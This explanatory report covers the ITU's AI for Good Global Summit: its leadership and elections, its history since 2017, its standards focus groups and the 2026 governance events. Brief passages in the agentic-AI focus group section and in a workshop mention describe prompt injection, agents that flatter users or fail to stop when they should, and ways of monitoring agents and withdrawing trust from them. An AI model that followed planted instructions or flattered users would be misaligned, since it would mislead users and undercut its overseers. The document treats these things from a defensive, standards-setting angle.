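# Who leads the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva

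## Who leads the summit and how they are chosen

Doreen Bogdan-Martin leads the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly meeting in Geneva on the uses and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She is Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations (UN) agency for digital technologies, which has run the summit since 2017. The ITU's member states elected Bogdan-Martin, an American who took office on 1 January 2023, and gave her a second term on 12 November 2026. As the summit's public head, she welcomed participants and gave a keynote in July 2026, which the ITU published as Bogdan-Martin (2026), *Together for AI for Good*. Frederic (Fred) Werner, the ITU's chief of strategic engagement, holds an unelected staff post and directs strategy and operations for AI for Good, the wider programme around the summit.

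The first summit, in June 2017, drew just over 400 people, by the ITU's count. In July 2026 the summit took place in the same week as the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development, and the two events together drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

### The ITU and its elections

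The ITU was founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraph traffic between countries. It became a UN specialised agency in 1947 (ITU, 2022) and now coordinates the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. It has 194 member states. Unusually for a UN body, it also admits more than 1,000 companies and over 150 academic institutions as members, according to Cartwright's *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, an article on the programme's own website. Only member states vote on who runs the agency.

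They do so at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years and is the ITU's highest policy-making body. The conference sets the agency's strategy, adopts its financial plan and fills its senior posts, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). The five full-time management posts are the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of three bureaus. The Radiocommunication Bureau looks after the treaty on radio spectrum, the Standardization Bureau supports work on technical standards, and the Development Bureau works on internet access and digital skills in developing countries. The conference also picks the 48 states on the ITU Council, which governs the agency between conferences and controls its budget, and the 12 members of the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the spectrum treaty.

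A candidate needs a majority, evidently counted only from ballots that name a candidate. In the 2022 vote for Secretary-General, 172 states took part, but the threshold was 83, just over half of the 164 votes that went to the two candidates. The 2022 vote for Standardization Bureau director fits the same rule, with a threshold of 90 for the 179 votes shared by three candidates. If nobody reaches the threshold, the states vote again. The 2026 contest for deputy went to a third round, according to the headline of The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026).

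Terms last four years, and an official may win re-election to the same post once.

### From Houlin Zhao to Doreen Bogdan-Martin

Houlin Zhao of China was Secretary-General when the summit began. An engineer by training, he had been Deputy Secretary-General for eight years when member states elected him Secretary-General in Busan, South Korea, in October 2014 (ITU, 2014). Four years later, in Dubai, he ran unopposed and won 176 of 178 votes. His next term, which Satellite Markets' *ITU Re-elects Zhao as Director-General* (2018) called his "second, and last", ran from the start of 2019 to the end of 2022.

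The same Dubai conference, in 2018, elected Bogdan-Martin director of the Development Bureau, her first elected office. She won narrowly, with 95 votes where she needed 89, according to IP-Watch (2018). That made her the first woman in any of the ITU's top elected posts. She holds a master's degree in international communications policy from American University in Washington, and she ran the ITU's department for strategic planning and membership from 2008 to 2018. Her official biography, in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025 Speakers*, also credits her with helping to set up the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which promotes internet access, and with leading the ITU's side of Giga, a project with the UN children's agency UNICEF to connect every school in the world. Her background is in getting people online rather than in AI.

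Bogdan-Martin ran for the top job at the next conference, in Bucharest, against Rashid Ismailov of Russia, a former deputy telecoms minister according to International Business Times. President Joe Biden publicly backed her nine days before the vote. On 29 September 2022 she won by 139 votes to 25, according to the ITU's official count (2022). *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022), in Communications Daily, reports that telecoms industry officials had expected her to win, but not by that much. She became the first woman to head the agency in its 157 years, and the first American since 1965.

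That contest was also part of a long dispute between governments over how far the UN should govern the internet. The United States and its allies wanted to leave governance to cooperation among companies, civil society and governments, while Russia and China favoured control by states. Fiona Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, describes the ITU as the setting for that conflict and judges that the American side has largely prevailed. She managed internet policy for the US government, so she is not neutral, but the size of the 2022 margin supports her judgment, at least about the ITU's leadership.

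Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term in Doha in November 2026. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* notes that the United States, now under the Trump administration, sponsored her again. She received 164 of the 173 votes cast, with 83 needed. By the arithmetic above, the other nine ballots probably named no one. Her total is a poor measure of how governments judge her work, on AI or anything else, because Zhao did even better when he ran unopposed. Her 139 votes against a real opponent in 2022 are better evidence of her standing among governments, although no state thought it worthwhile to put up a rival in 2026.

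She is still serving her first term, and her second runs from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2030. She cannot stand for the same post again, because holders can be re-elected only once. After the vote she told reporters that her priorities were to connect the two billion people who remain offline, push for "safe and resilient innovation", and make the ITU more agile. AI fits under the second priority, though Gulf Times did not report her mentioning AI.

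### The team elected in Doha

Three of the five top posts change hands at the new year.

| Post | 2023–2026 | 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | Doreen Bogdan-Martin |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Tomas Lamanauskas (Lithuania) | Adel Darwish (Bahrain) |
| Director, Standardization Bureau | Seizo Onoe (Japan) | Seizo Onoe |
| Director, Radiocommunication Bureau | Mario Maniewicz (Uruguay) | Eric Fournier (France) |
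| Director, Development Bureau | Cosmas Zavazava (Zimbabwe) | Nele Leosk (Estonia) |

Onoe matters most to the summit after Bogdan-Martin, because the programme grew out of his bureau. He is a mobile network engineer who spent four decades at the Japanese telephone company NTT and its mobile arm NTT DOCOMO, where he became chief technology officer in 2012, according to the curriculum vitae the ITU circulated for the 2026 election. He was first elected to head the bureau in 2022 with 93 votes, against 65 for Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia and 21 for Thomas Zielke of Germany (ITU, 2022). He was re-elected on 13 November 2026 as the only candidate, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026).

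Darwish, who needed at least three rounds to win, succeeds Lamanauskas as deputy. In the surprise of the conference, Leosk unseated Zavazava, the sitting director. Zavazava's defeat leaves no African in the five posts. Russia holds none of them either, which Alexander attributes to its invasion of Ukraine. China also holds none, but it won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, as did the United States.

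### Who does what at the summit

The Secretary-General answers to member states for everything the ITU does, including the summit, and speaks for it in public, but she does not organise the summit herself. That work started in the Standardization Bureau, where Reinhard Scholl, a physicist who had worked at Siemens and the European standards body ETSI, was deputy to the director. Scholl was also managing director of AI for Good from 2017 to 2023 and then chaired the programme of the 2024 summit, according to IVECF's conference profile, *Mr. Reinhard Scholl*. That he held both jobs for years is the clearest sign that the summit was based in the bureau.

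Werner worked in the same bureau. An undated profile, TechTarget's *Fred Werner*, lists him as head of the bureau's strategic engagement division. Another, RegHorizon's *Frederic Werner*, gives the two titles he uses now, Chief of Strategic Engagement at the ITU and Chief of Strategy and Operations for AI for Good, and mentions no bureau. Before the ITU he ran communications and programmes at ETIS, a Brussels association of telecoms companies, and marketing at a European organisation for product certification. Much of his job is still communications and partnerships, including speaking at technology conferences, giving interviews and recruiting partners. Cartwright calls him the "driving force" behind the summit and credits him with helping to build a network of more than 55,000 members in 180 countries. This praise comes from the programme's own website, so it is better evidence of how AI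 for Good presents him than of how much he decides.

Switzerland, the host country, co-convenes the summit, and the head of its department for economic affairs, education and research was listed as a speaker for 2025. The other partners are UN bodies. Their number has risen from 40, according to a profile of Scholl from about 2023, to 53 at the 2025 summit, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. At the first summit, the World Health Organization led the session on health, the World Food Programme and the UN's agricultural fund led the one on hunger, and UNICEF led the one on disaster relief.

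### Who founded it

The press often describes Werner as a founder of the summit. GZERO Media, which covers geopolitics, has called him "a summit co-founder" and, in *Empowering local communities using AI* in July 2026, "AI for Good co-creator". RegHorizon also calls him a "co-creator". TechTarget more cautiously says he was "instrumental in the creation" of the summit.

Both IVECF and GEO's *Reinhard Scholl*, a profile from an intergovernmental group on earth observation, call Scholl a co-founder too. The summit also has origins outside the ITU, at the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions. One of these, the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, rewarded teams that used AI on problems such as malaria and disaster prediction. The ITU's own history of the programme traces the "spark" to its collaboration with that competition. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit* also describes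 the summit as a joint project and dates the plan to 2016. Elsewhere, AI Commons places the decisive meeting between leaders of the two organisations early that year. An article on the ITU's website, written from the XPRIZE side, says the two came together "to co-create and launch" the summit three years before the article was written. It mentions an upcoming ceremony in April 2020, so its dating roughly agrees.

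Accounts differ more on which individuals deserve credit. IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good* thanks Zhao; Marcus Shingles, then chief executive of XPRIZE; and Chaesub Lee of South Korea, then director of the Standardization Bureau. It also calls Stephen Ibaraki, an investor and writer, a "key contributor". Ibaraki wrote for the same outlet, so that part is close to a self-description.

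The best evidence is the programme of the first meeting, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), because it dates from the event itself and wasn't written afterwards to claim credit. It lists the ITU and XPRIZE as the hosts. Zhao and Shingles spoke at the opening and the close, Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, sent a video message, and Ibaraki moderated the welcome session. Lee sat on two panels about what should come next. Neither Werner nor Scholl appears in any session over the three days. This is only weak evidence against their claims, since conference organisers often don't appear on stage. But their claims rest on later profiles and interviews, and speakers commonly supply such descriptions themselves. Scholl's claim is better supported than Werner's because his profile also gives him a specific post from the first year.

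Werner can therefore fairly be called a "co-founder" only if the term means one of several people at two organisations. XPRIZE's *AI & Data For The Benefit of Humanity* once described the summit as an event that XPRIZE organised "in partnership with" the ITU. But by 2025 the ITU listed the organisers as itself, the 53 UN agencies and Switzerland, leaving out XPRIZE.

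## The first summits under Houlin Zhao and the standards groups that followed

The ITU and XPRIZE held the first summit at the ITU's headquarters from 7 to 9 June 2017, with 20 other UN agencies as partners. Its main aim was to find ways AI could help reach the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on poverty, health, the environment and other matters that UN member states want to meet by 2030. *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), the ITU's press release for the opening, said the meeting would "in parallel" look for ways to keep AI development safe and ethical.

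The ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) records over 500 participants. The first day consisted of talks on what AI could already do and where it was heading. Participants then split into 16 "breakthrough" groups on subjects such as privacy, jobs, hunger and smart cities, and each group drew up suggestions. Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE chaired the programme committee, which included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google.

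### What Zhao said, and what others said about risk

Zhao began his opening address with the board game Go, at which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten the South Korean master Lee Sedol in 2016. He then retold a conversation from the day before with the chairman of Nokia, the Finnish telecoms company. The chairman thought the 2016 program had still played like a very good human, but that by 2017 the top players could not win a single match and the machine "looks like God". He wondered whether machines would treat patients better than doctors do, and whether they might one day act as judges. He also worried that governments were not keeping up.

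Zhao barely discussed risk in his speech. According to the ITU's rough transcript, he mentioned that the heads of UN agencies had "some concerns with some proposals" on AI, but he didn't say what the concerns were. He reassured the audience that human imagination was still stronger than anything a machine had. Most of the speech was about working with industry and the ITU's history in technical standards. He also disclosed that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed an advisory committee on AI and then decided to wait for the summit's results.

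Other speakers were much more direct. Guterres, in a video message, named cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and jobs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said no multilateral standards covered military uses of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared giving a machine a goal to King Midas's wish, because a very capable system will do exactly what people ask, and they will regret it if they asked for the wrong thing. Joseph Konstan of the University of Minnesota said autonomous weapons could annihilate humanity in minutes. Severe risks were therefore part of the summit's discussions from the start, although its host hardly mentioned them.

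The 16 groups' suggestions varied a lot in ambition. The privacy group wanted model laws that countries could adopt independently. Participants in the ethics session discussed how to monitor an AI system's activity and decide what level of risk should trigger a "kill switch". Another group wanted AI systems to be ethically assessed before deployment. Participants also proposed a "CERN for AI", a shared research institution modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, and a non-profit body to bring money, data and researchers together on humanitarian projects. One group debated a tax on AI to offset job losses but reached no clear direction, and none of these ideas came with a budget or a deadline.

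Thomas Wiegand, executive director of Germany's Heinrich Hertz Institute, made a more modest suggestion that suited the ITU better. He said that the use of machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, could well be standardised in communications. The ITU already wrote standards for communications networks, so it could take this up without a new mandate from governments. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington was sceptical of fixed rules for AI in general. He argued that the technology changes so fast that any fixed set would soon allow and forbid the wrong things. His objection applies more to standards for judging whether an AI system behaves acceptably than to standards for connecting equipment. The ITU later tried to write both kinds.

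### From dialogue to projects, 2018 to 2022

Zhao wanted the second summit, from 15 to 17 May 2018, to produce "concrete projects", so the organisers changed the format. The ITU's *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018) describes the new format as matchmaking between "problem owners" and "solution owners". Teams spent the second day proposing projects that could start soon, and on the third day participants judged whether the ideas were feasible and would work on a large scale. The news service Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported growing interest among UN leaders in using AI for health and agriculture.

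The teams produced 35 proposals, according to the ITU's *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018). Fifteen were about health care, including software to detect impending loss of vision. Seven were about cities, and four were about using satellite images for purposes such as predicting deforestation and insuring small farmers. The remaining nine were about trust in AI, including plans to study how ideas of trust differ between cultures, how policymakers could encourage unbiased datasets, and how developing countries could stay stable as automation affected jobs. These nine were the closest the 2018 projects came to AI safety, and they mostly concerned fairness and public confidence.

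Zhao said a little more about risk than he had the year before. In the ITU's transcript of the opening, *AI for Good Global Summit Welcome Address* (2018), he noted that big data had serious implications for privacy and security, and he called for safe and inclusive AI. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), spoke at greater length about safeguards and said governments needed "appropriate guardrails". Mukhisa Kituyi, who led the UN's trade and development body, complained about scaremongering over AI "monsters".

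At the closing session, Zhao called AI for Good an "unstoppable" movement. The summit had drawn more than 800 people from over 60 countries, but he admitted that few came from Africa, where he had promoted it only the week before, too late for many experts to arrange the trip (both remarks are in the ITU's closing transcript).

The number of proposals is a poor guide to what the summit achieved, because many of them may never have gone further. In ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020), the ITU's examples from the 2018 and 2019 summits were two standards groups, on health and driving, and a plan called AI Commons. AI Commons was the main theme of the third summit, held from 28 to 31 May 2019. Participants concluded that promising projects stayed small because each team had to find its own data, software and computing power, and they wanted a shared supply of all three. Zhao backed the idea,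 saying that AI and data "need to be a shared resource" (ITU, 2019).

The pandemic then moved the summit online. The ITU's *Ready for AI for Good Breakthrough Days* (2020) describes that year's edition as a programme of talks through the year, with "Breakthrough Days" on gender equality, food security and pandemics from 21 to 30 September. Zhao presented the change as a chance to reach more people. AI for Good remained a year-round digital platform in 2021, according to the ITU's *UN activities on AI report to launch at WTPF-21*.

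On 1 February 2022 the ITU added the AI for Good Neural Network, a networking site that used AI to match people who had a problem with people who might solve it. By then AI for Good had twice as many UN partners as the first summit. In the ITU's *Artificial intelligence turbo-charges AI for Good* (2022), Zhao said the site would "stimulate meaningful action" and bring in more partners, but he did not mention risk. When his term ended that December, the summit was still mainly a place to promote useful applications, as it had been when he started it. The standards groups came closer to setting rules.

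### How a focus group works

The ITU's study groups write its standards. Each is a permanent committee of governments, companies and other members that covers one technical area. When a subject is too new for them, or most of the experts are outsiders, the ITU can set up a focus group, a temporary body that does the preliminary work. The ITU calls it an "arms-length" entity, largely free to choose how it works.

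A focus group starts with a written proposal. At least four ITU members from different countries must commit to supporting the group, and its subject must not duplicate work already under way. If the subject clearly belongs to one study group, that study group can create the focus group and become its parent. If it involves several, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group, which coordinates the ITU's standards work, decides. These rules come from the revised procedure in the ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024).

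Anyone from an ITU member country who is willing to contribute may join a group, but the chair must come from a government or a full member of the standards sector. A group cannot change its own remit. It should normally finish within 9 to 12 months, although its parent group can extend that. It might deliver a technical specification, a survey of gaps in existing standards, or draft text for a new one. Participants approve these documents by consensus and send them to the parent group.

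A focus group's text is not yet an ITU standard. The study group can use it, rewrite it or ignore it. The advisory group acknowledges that rewriting has been common because many participants have never drafted a technical specification. It now recommends training them and putting experienced people in charge.

If the study group does want a standard, its members turn the text into a draft Recommendation. When they think the draft is ready, they "consent" to it at a meeting. Governments and member companies then normally have four weeks to comment, a stage the ITU calls "last call". This quick route is open only to Recommendations without policy or regulatory implications, according to a notice to members (ITU, 2023). Others require a formal consultation of governments. The quick route therefore suits a standard for a network interface much more obviously than one on how far people must supervise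 an AI system.

Even an approved Recommendation is voluntary unless a country adopts it in national law, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopaedia. Many companies follow ITU standards anyway because their products would otherwise not work with other companies' products. In 2017 Zhao gave the example of H.264, the format used for much of the video on smartphones. A voluntary AI safety standard needs some other source of pressure, such as a regulator or a large customer, because an AI system that skips a safety test can still work perfectly well for its buyer.

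### The health group as an example

The Focus Group on AI for Health grew out of the 2018 summit, where participants discussed a study platform that the ITU and the WHO would support. The two agencies set up the group that July to create a framework for measuring how well medical AI systems perform.

The method was benchmarking. Two developers of programs that check photographs of the eye for signs of disease may each report high accuracy, but each on its own images, from its own hospitals. A benchmark runs both programs on the same images, for which doctors have already established the correct diagnoses, and scores them in the same way. The developers must not have seen the images beforehand, or a program could do well by having learned the answers. The choice of images also matters, since a program that works in one country may fail on patients elsewhere. Abha Saxena of the WHO had raised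 a similar concern in 2017, when she asked how the industry would make sure its algorithms included developing countries.

At the first summit, Margaret Chan, who led the WHO until 2017, asked whether a patient could sue a machine for malpractice if a smartphone app missed a symptom. Benchmarking can measure how often an app misses symptoms, but liability depends on national law.

The focus group lasted about five years, far longer than the usual 9 to 12 months. In 2023 the ITU, the WHO and the UN's intellectual property agency launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health as its successor. A permanent programme makes sense because medical systems change and tests need fresh data. But the focus group's work does not oblige hospitals or regulators to test anything.

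### From 5G to robots

The group on machine learning for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, took up the subject Wiegand had suggested. It worked out what machine learning would need from a network's design, data formats and connections between parts. By 2020 the ITU had published three standards in this field, including one on overall architecture (Y.3172) and one on handling data (Y.3174).

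The group on autonomous driving set out to create standards for monitoring how the AI "driver" of a vehicle behaves on the road. The group on natural disasters looked at how AI could help countries manage them. Others covered agriculture, autonomous networks and the environmental impact of AI and other new technologies.

The newer groups continue both lines of work. One covers AI-native networks, which have AI built in from the start. Another covers multimedia and embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot. A third covers AI in smart cities.

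### Standards for AI agents

In response to AI agents, the ITU (2026) announced the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI at the summit on 9 July 2026. The group is the ITU's most direct attempt so far to deal with how AI systems behave. Its parent, Study Group 17, handles security and had reported on the new group's remit after its June meeting (ITU). The co-chairs are Debora Comparin of the French technology company Thales and Banifatemi, who had chaired the programme committee of the first summit nine years earlier. Bogdan-Martin said at the launch that the future of AI "depends on trust".

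Suppose that an agent contacts a bank to pay for someone's flight. The bank needs to know which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents, what that person has allowed it to do, and whether that permission is still valid. Existing systems can provide some of this information. X.509, an ITU standard for digital certificates, already helps web browsers check that a website is genuine. The focus group may study how to extend X.509 to agents, and how to design a digital record of what a person has authorised an agent to do.

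An agent with valid credentials can still behave badly. It may misunderstand an instruction or follow a malicious one hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The ITU lists prompt injection and false identities among the main risks, and warns that unintended behaviour is a growing danger.

The group's terms of reference, published by the ITU, therefore treat trust as something to re-evaluate continually. Possible projects include defining an agent's normal behaviour, detecting departures from it, and withdrawing trust when they occur. Another would specify when a human must step in and what records an agent must leave for later inspection. This work overlaps with AI safety research, where a central concern is how to keep control of a system that acts by itself.

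The terms also exclude AI governance and the protocols that agents use. The group can describe how a bank should recognise and monitor an agent, but it cannot address who may build or release a powerful one. Study Group 17 has asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, to coordinate its work on agents with the ITU's in a letter to that body (ITU, 2026).

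Banks and shops have a commercial reason to adopt a common way of identifying agents, which is one half of the remit. Phone makers had a similar reason to adopt a common video standard. Banks and shops have less reason to agree on the other half, how well an agent must behave, especially if a strict test would exclude products they want to use.

The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) fairly describes the ITU as starting with "a focus group rather than a rulebook". The group's timetable is slow for a fast-moving technology. The ITU planned a first meeting in Paris in November 2026 and a second in Geneva in January 2027. If the group takes the usual 9 to 12 months from its first meeting, it will finish in the second half of 2027, and any Recommendation would come later.

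### What the count of 470 standards includes

The ITU counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications. That total includes approved Recommendations, other documents and work still in development, so the number of finished AI standards is smaller. A short technical supplement also counts the same as a major standard.

Most of the work probably concerns telecoms. In the 2020 magazine Chaesub Lee, then director of the Standardization Bureau, went through the ITU's recent standards on AI and machine learning. He identified ten by number, leaving aside the video formats he mentioned as background:

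| Subject | Standards Lee named |
|---|---|
| Machine learning in 5G and later networks | Y.3172, Y.3173, Y.3174 |
| Quality of streamed video and of voice calls | P.1203, P.1204, P.565 |
| Network analysis and fault-finding | E.475 |
| Managing telecoms services and equipment | M.3041 |
| Cable networks | J.1600 |
| Energy use in data centres | L.1305 |

All ten help companies run networks and data centres or measure the quality of a service. None sets out how to stop an AI system from deceiving people, causing harm or escaping human control. The sample is small, and the head of a telecoms standards office chose it before chatbots and agents became common, so it cannot give an exact share for 2026. It does suggest that little of the older work behind the total deals with AI safety.

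The ITU also works with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish standards for industry in general. The three share a patent policy that ITU focus groups must also apply, and they jointly published the video format H.265 as a standard. They can thus agree on demanding technical details, though a video format is much easier to test than an AI agent's judgment.

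More recent work comes closer to safety. Study Group 17's agenda for June 2026 included the security of generative AI. At another workshop that year, the ITU scheduled talks on testing AI systems for obsequiousness, or telling users what they want to hear, and on overeager agents that do not stop when they should. Researchers and companies gave these talks, which do not have the standing of an ITU Recommendation.

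## AI governance at the summit under Doreen Bogdan-Martin

Bogdan-Martin's first summit as Secretary-General was in July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was apparently the first in-person summit since 2019. ITU's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* (2026) counts the 2026 edition as the seventh, which is correct only if the online years are excluded.

Bogdan-Martin described three possible futures at the 2023 summit and repeated them to journalists the next April, in remarks that the ITU published as *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024). In the first, AI transforms health care, ends worries about food and helps the world reach the Sustainable Development Goals. In the second, bias, misinformation, job losses and security problems outweigh the benefits. In the third, a handful of rich countries with enough computing power lead AI research, and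 everyone else falls further behind. She said the outcome would depend on how well the world governed AI. She gave governance a much larger place than Zhao had in his speeches, but none of the three futures, as she retold them, involved people losing control of an AI system.

### AI Governance Day

By April 2024 Bogdan-Martin thought that "everything has changed" and that the most visible change was governments starting to regulate AI. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act and to national efforts in the United States, India and China. But when the ITU surveyed its member states, only 15% of those that replied had an AI policy. She has sometimes said that 85% of all members lack one, but the survey figure applies only to those that replied.

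The ITU added AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, the day before the main summit. In her welcome, Bogdan-Martin explained the addition by saying that the risks of AI, not its benefits, "keep us all awake at night" (Bogdan-Martin, 2024, *AI Governance Day*).

Government leaders and AI experts spent the morning at round tables, discussing how AI might develop and how to put governance frameworks into practice and make them inclusive and trusted. Developing countries described their own experience, and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI joined remotely. In the afternoon a wider audience heard the results. The audience included ISO, the IEC and people who had worked on internet governance since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) two decades earlier. Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* records a session on how UN agencies coordinate their work on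 AI. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, have led that coordination together since 2021.

Nobody negotiated rules that day, but Bogdan-Martin concluded from the morning that AI governance needs three things: technical standards, respect for human rights and inclusion, and help for countries that lack skills and equipment. The ITU already works on technical standards and helps such countries.

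The most concrete result was a promise by the ITU, ISO and the IEC to build a unified framework for AI standards. Bogdan-Martin described it the next morning in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Opening keynote* (2024). Okonji's *ITU*, a report for the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, lists two other announcements from the summit. One was a joint effort on standards for watermarking AI-made content and detecting deepfakes. Watermarks can help viewers recognise fake videos, but they don't settle what AI systems should be allowed to do. The other announcement was the AI for Good Impact Initiative, which was meant to help promising applications find funding and spread.

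### From a summit event to a UN process

The ITU focused the 2025 summit on AI agents. ITU's *AI agents for good?* (2025) warned that the new systems were cheaper and more widely available but "harder to regulate". Governance Day became the AI Governance Dialogue, which the head of the United Arab Emirates' telecoms regulator and France's special envoy for AI co-chaired on 10 July.

At a lunch meeting, participants discussed deepfakes, access to computing power and red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. One government representative asked the others for support. In the speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), Bogdan-Martin cited this as a sign that dialogue leads to cooperation, though she gave no example of help that followed. Participants in meetings earlier that week had found an urgent need to share methods for testing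 AI systems, and she offered to keep convening these meetings after the summit.

Bogdan-Martin's main argument was that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance, and that governments could hardly be expected to apply safeguards they had not helped to design. This is also the argument for holding such talks at the UN, where every country has a seat.

The UN General Assembly committed itself to a forum on AI governance in 2024 and created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance the following year. The first session met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the Geneva convention centre where the AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries,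 safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The governments' preference may help explain Bogdan-Martin's emphasis on access and skills, since they elect her.

The UN's new scientific panel on AI also presented its first report. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who served on the first summit's programme committee. The panel found that AI agents' capacity to do software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Guterres, by contrast, set out priorities of safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to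 IISD (2026), a research institute on sustainable development.

The ITU's role in the Dialogue was administrative. Bogdan-Martin (2026) told the opening session, in *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that the ITU and UNESCO coordinated the joint secretariat. She credited the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, with leading the Dialogue. A secretariat can influence a meeting through its preparation and its choice of experts, but the ITU has no say over what governments conclude. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the purpose the General Assembly set for the Dialogue, which is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and doesn't include writing binding rules.

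In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants thought the meeting had gone fairly well, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it may not be paired with the Geneva summit again.

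### How many people attend

The headline attendance figures cover more than the summit. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) does not make clear whether the joint total of 12,000 for the 2026 summit and WSIS Forum includes people who came only for the Global Dialogue. The 2025 figure of over 11,000 people from 169 countries also combines the summit with a WSIS meeting (ITU, 2025). Comparing either number with the roughly 500 people at the first summit would exaggerate the summit's growth.

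The Global Dialogue had over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states took part, but the EEAS count suggests that some were absent.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The Global Commission, unlike the Global Dialogue, is the ITU's own creation. Its founders announced it on 2 July 2026, and it first met on 8 July, during the summit. The co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, who runs the American software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair and the ITU provides the secretariat, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*.

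The technology news site ITEdgeNews published the names of all 44 founding members. Sorted by the posts they held in July 2026, most come from business:

| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives and investors | 27 | Andy Jassy (Amazon), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) |
| National leaders and ministers | 8 | Paul Kagame (Rwanda), Halla Tómasdóttir (Iceland), Josephine Teo (Singapore) |
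| Leaders of international organisations | 6 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (ITU), Khaled El-Enany (UNESCO), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (World Trade Organization) |
| Others | 3 | Vivek Badrinath (GSMA, a mobile industry association), Eric Salobir (Human Technology Foundation) |

At least one of those posts has changed. Jensen Huang joined as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 12 November 2026 the company announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would run it temporarily. If Huang keeps his seat, he can no longer make commitments on Nvidia's behalf.

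The Commission includes nobody from OpenAI or Meta, and nobody from the American or Chinese government. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The governments with the most power over AI developers are therefore not on the Commission, though some of the developers are.

The AI for Good Global Commission's stated purpose is to find "practical pathways" to trustworthy AI, responsible innovation and wider benefits. Its *About the Commission* sets out three areas of work: trust in AI, access to it, and its use on global problems. Members meet once a year at the summit and issue calls to action, which are short statements of priorities accompanied by specific initiatives. They can make promises for their own organisations, but the Commission cannot make anyone else comply.

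Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* expresses doubt that such a group can agree on concrete goals. Governments are far apart on regulation, and multinational companies may struggle to apply whatever the Commission calls responsible AI. At the launch, Benioff said that only a dialogue between all these groups would produce enough understanding to move forward. Kagame pointed to the Broadband Commission, which he has co-chaired for 16 years and on which the ITU modelled the new body. He said that it had "actually delivered results", because connectivity had risen on every continent. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times reported both speeches (allAfrica, *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation*, 2026).

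That is thin evidence, because connectivity would probably have risen without the Broadband Commission, since phone companies make money by adding customers. The comparison also works much better for access than for trust. Network operators and governments both want more people online, whereas a safety commitment might require a company to delay a product or spend money on tests that its rivals skip. Axios says the Commission may do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people who lack internet access, so its disagreement with the founders is mostly about the rest of the agenda.

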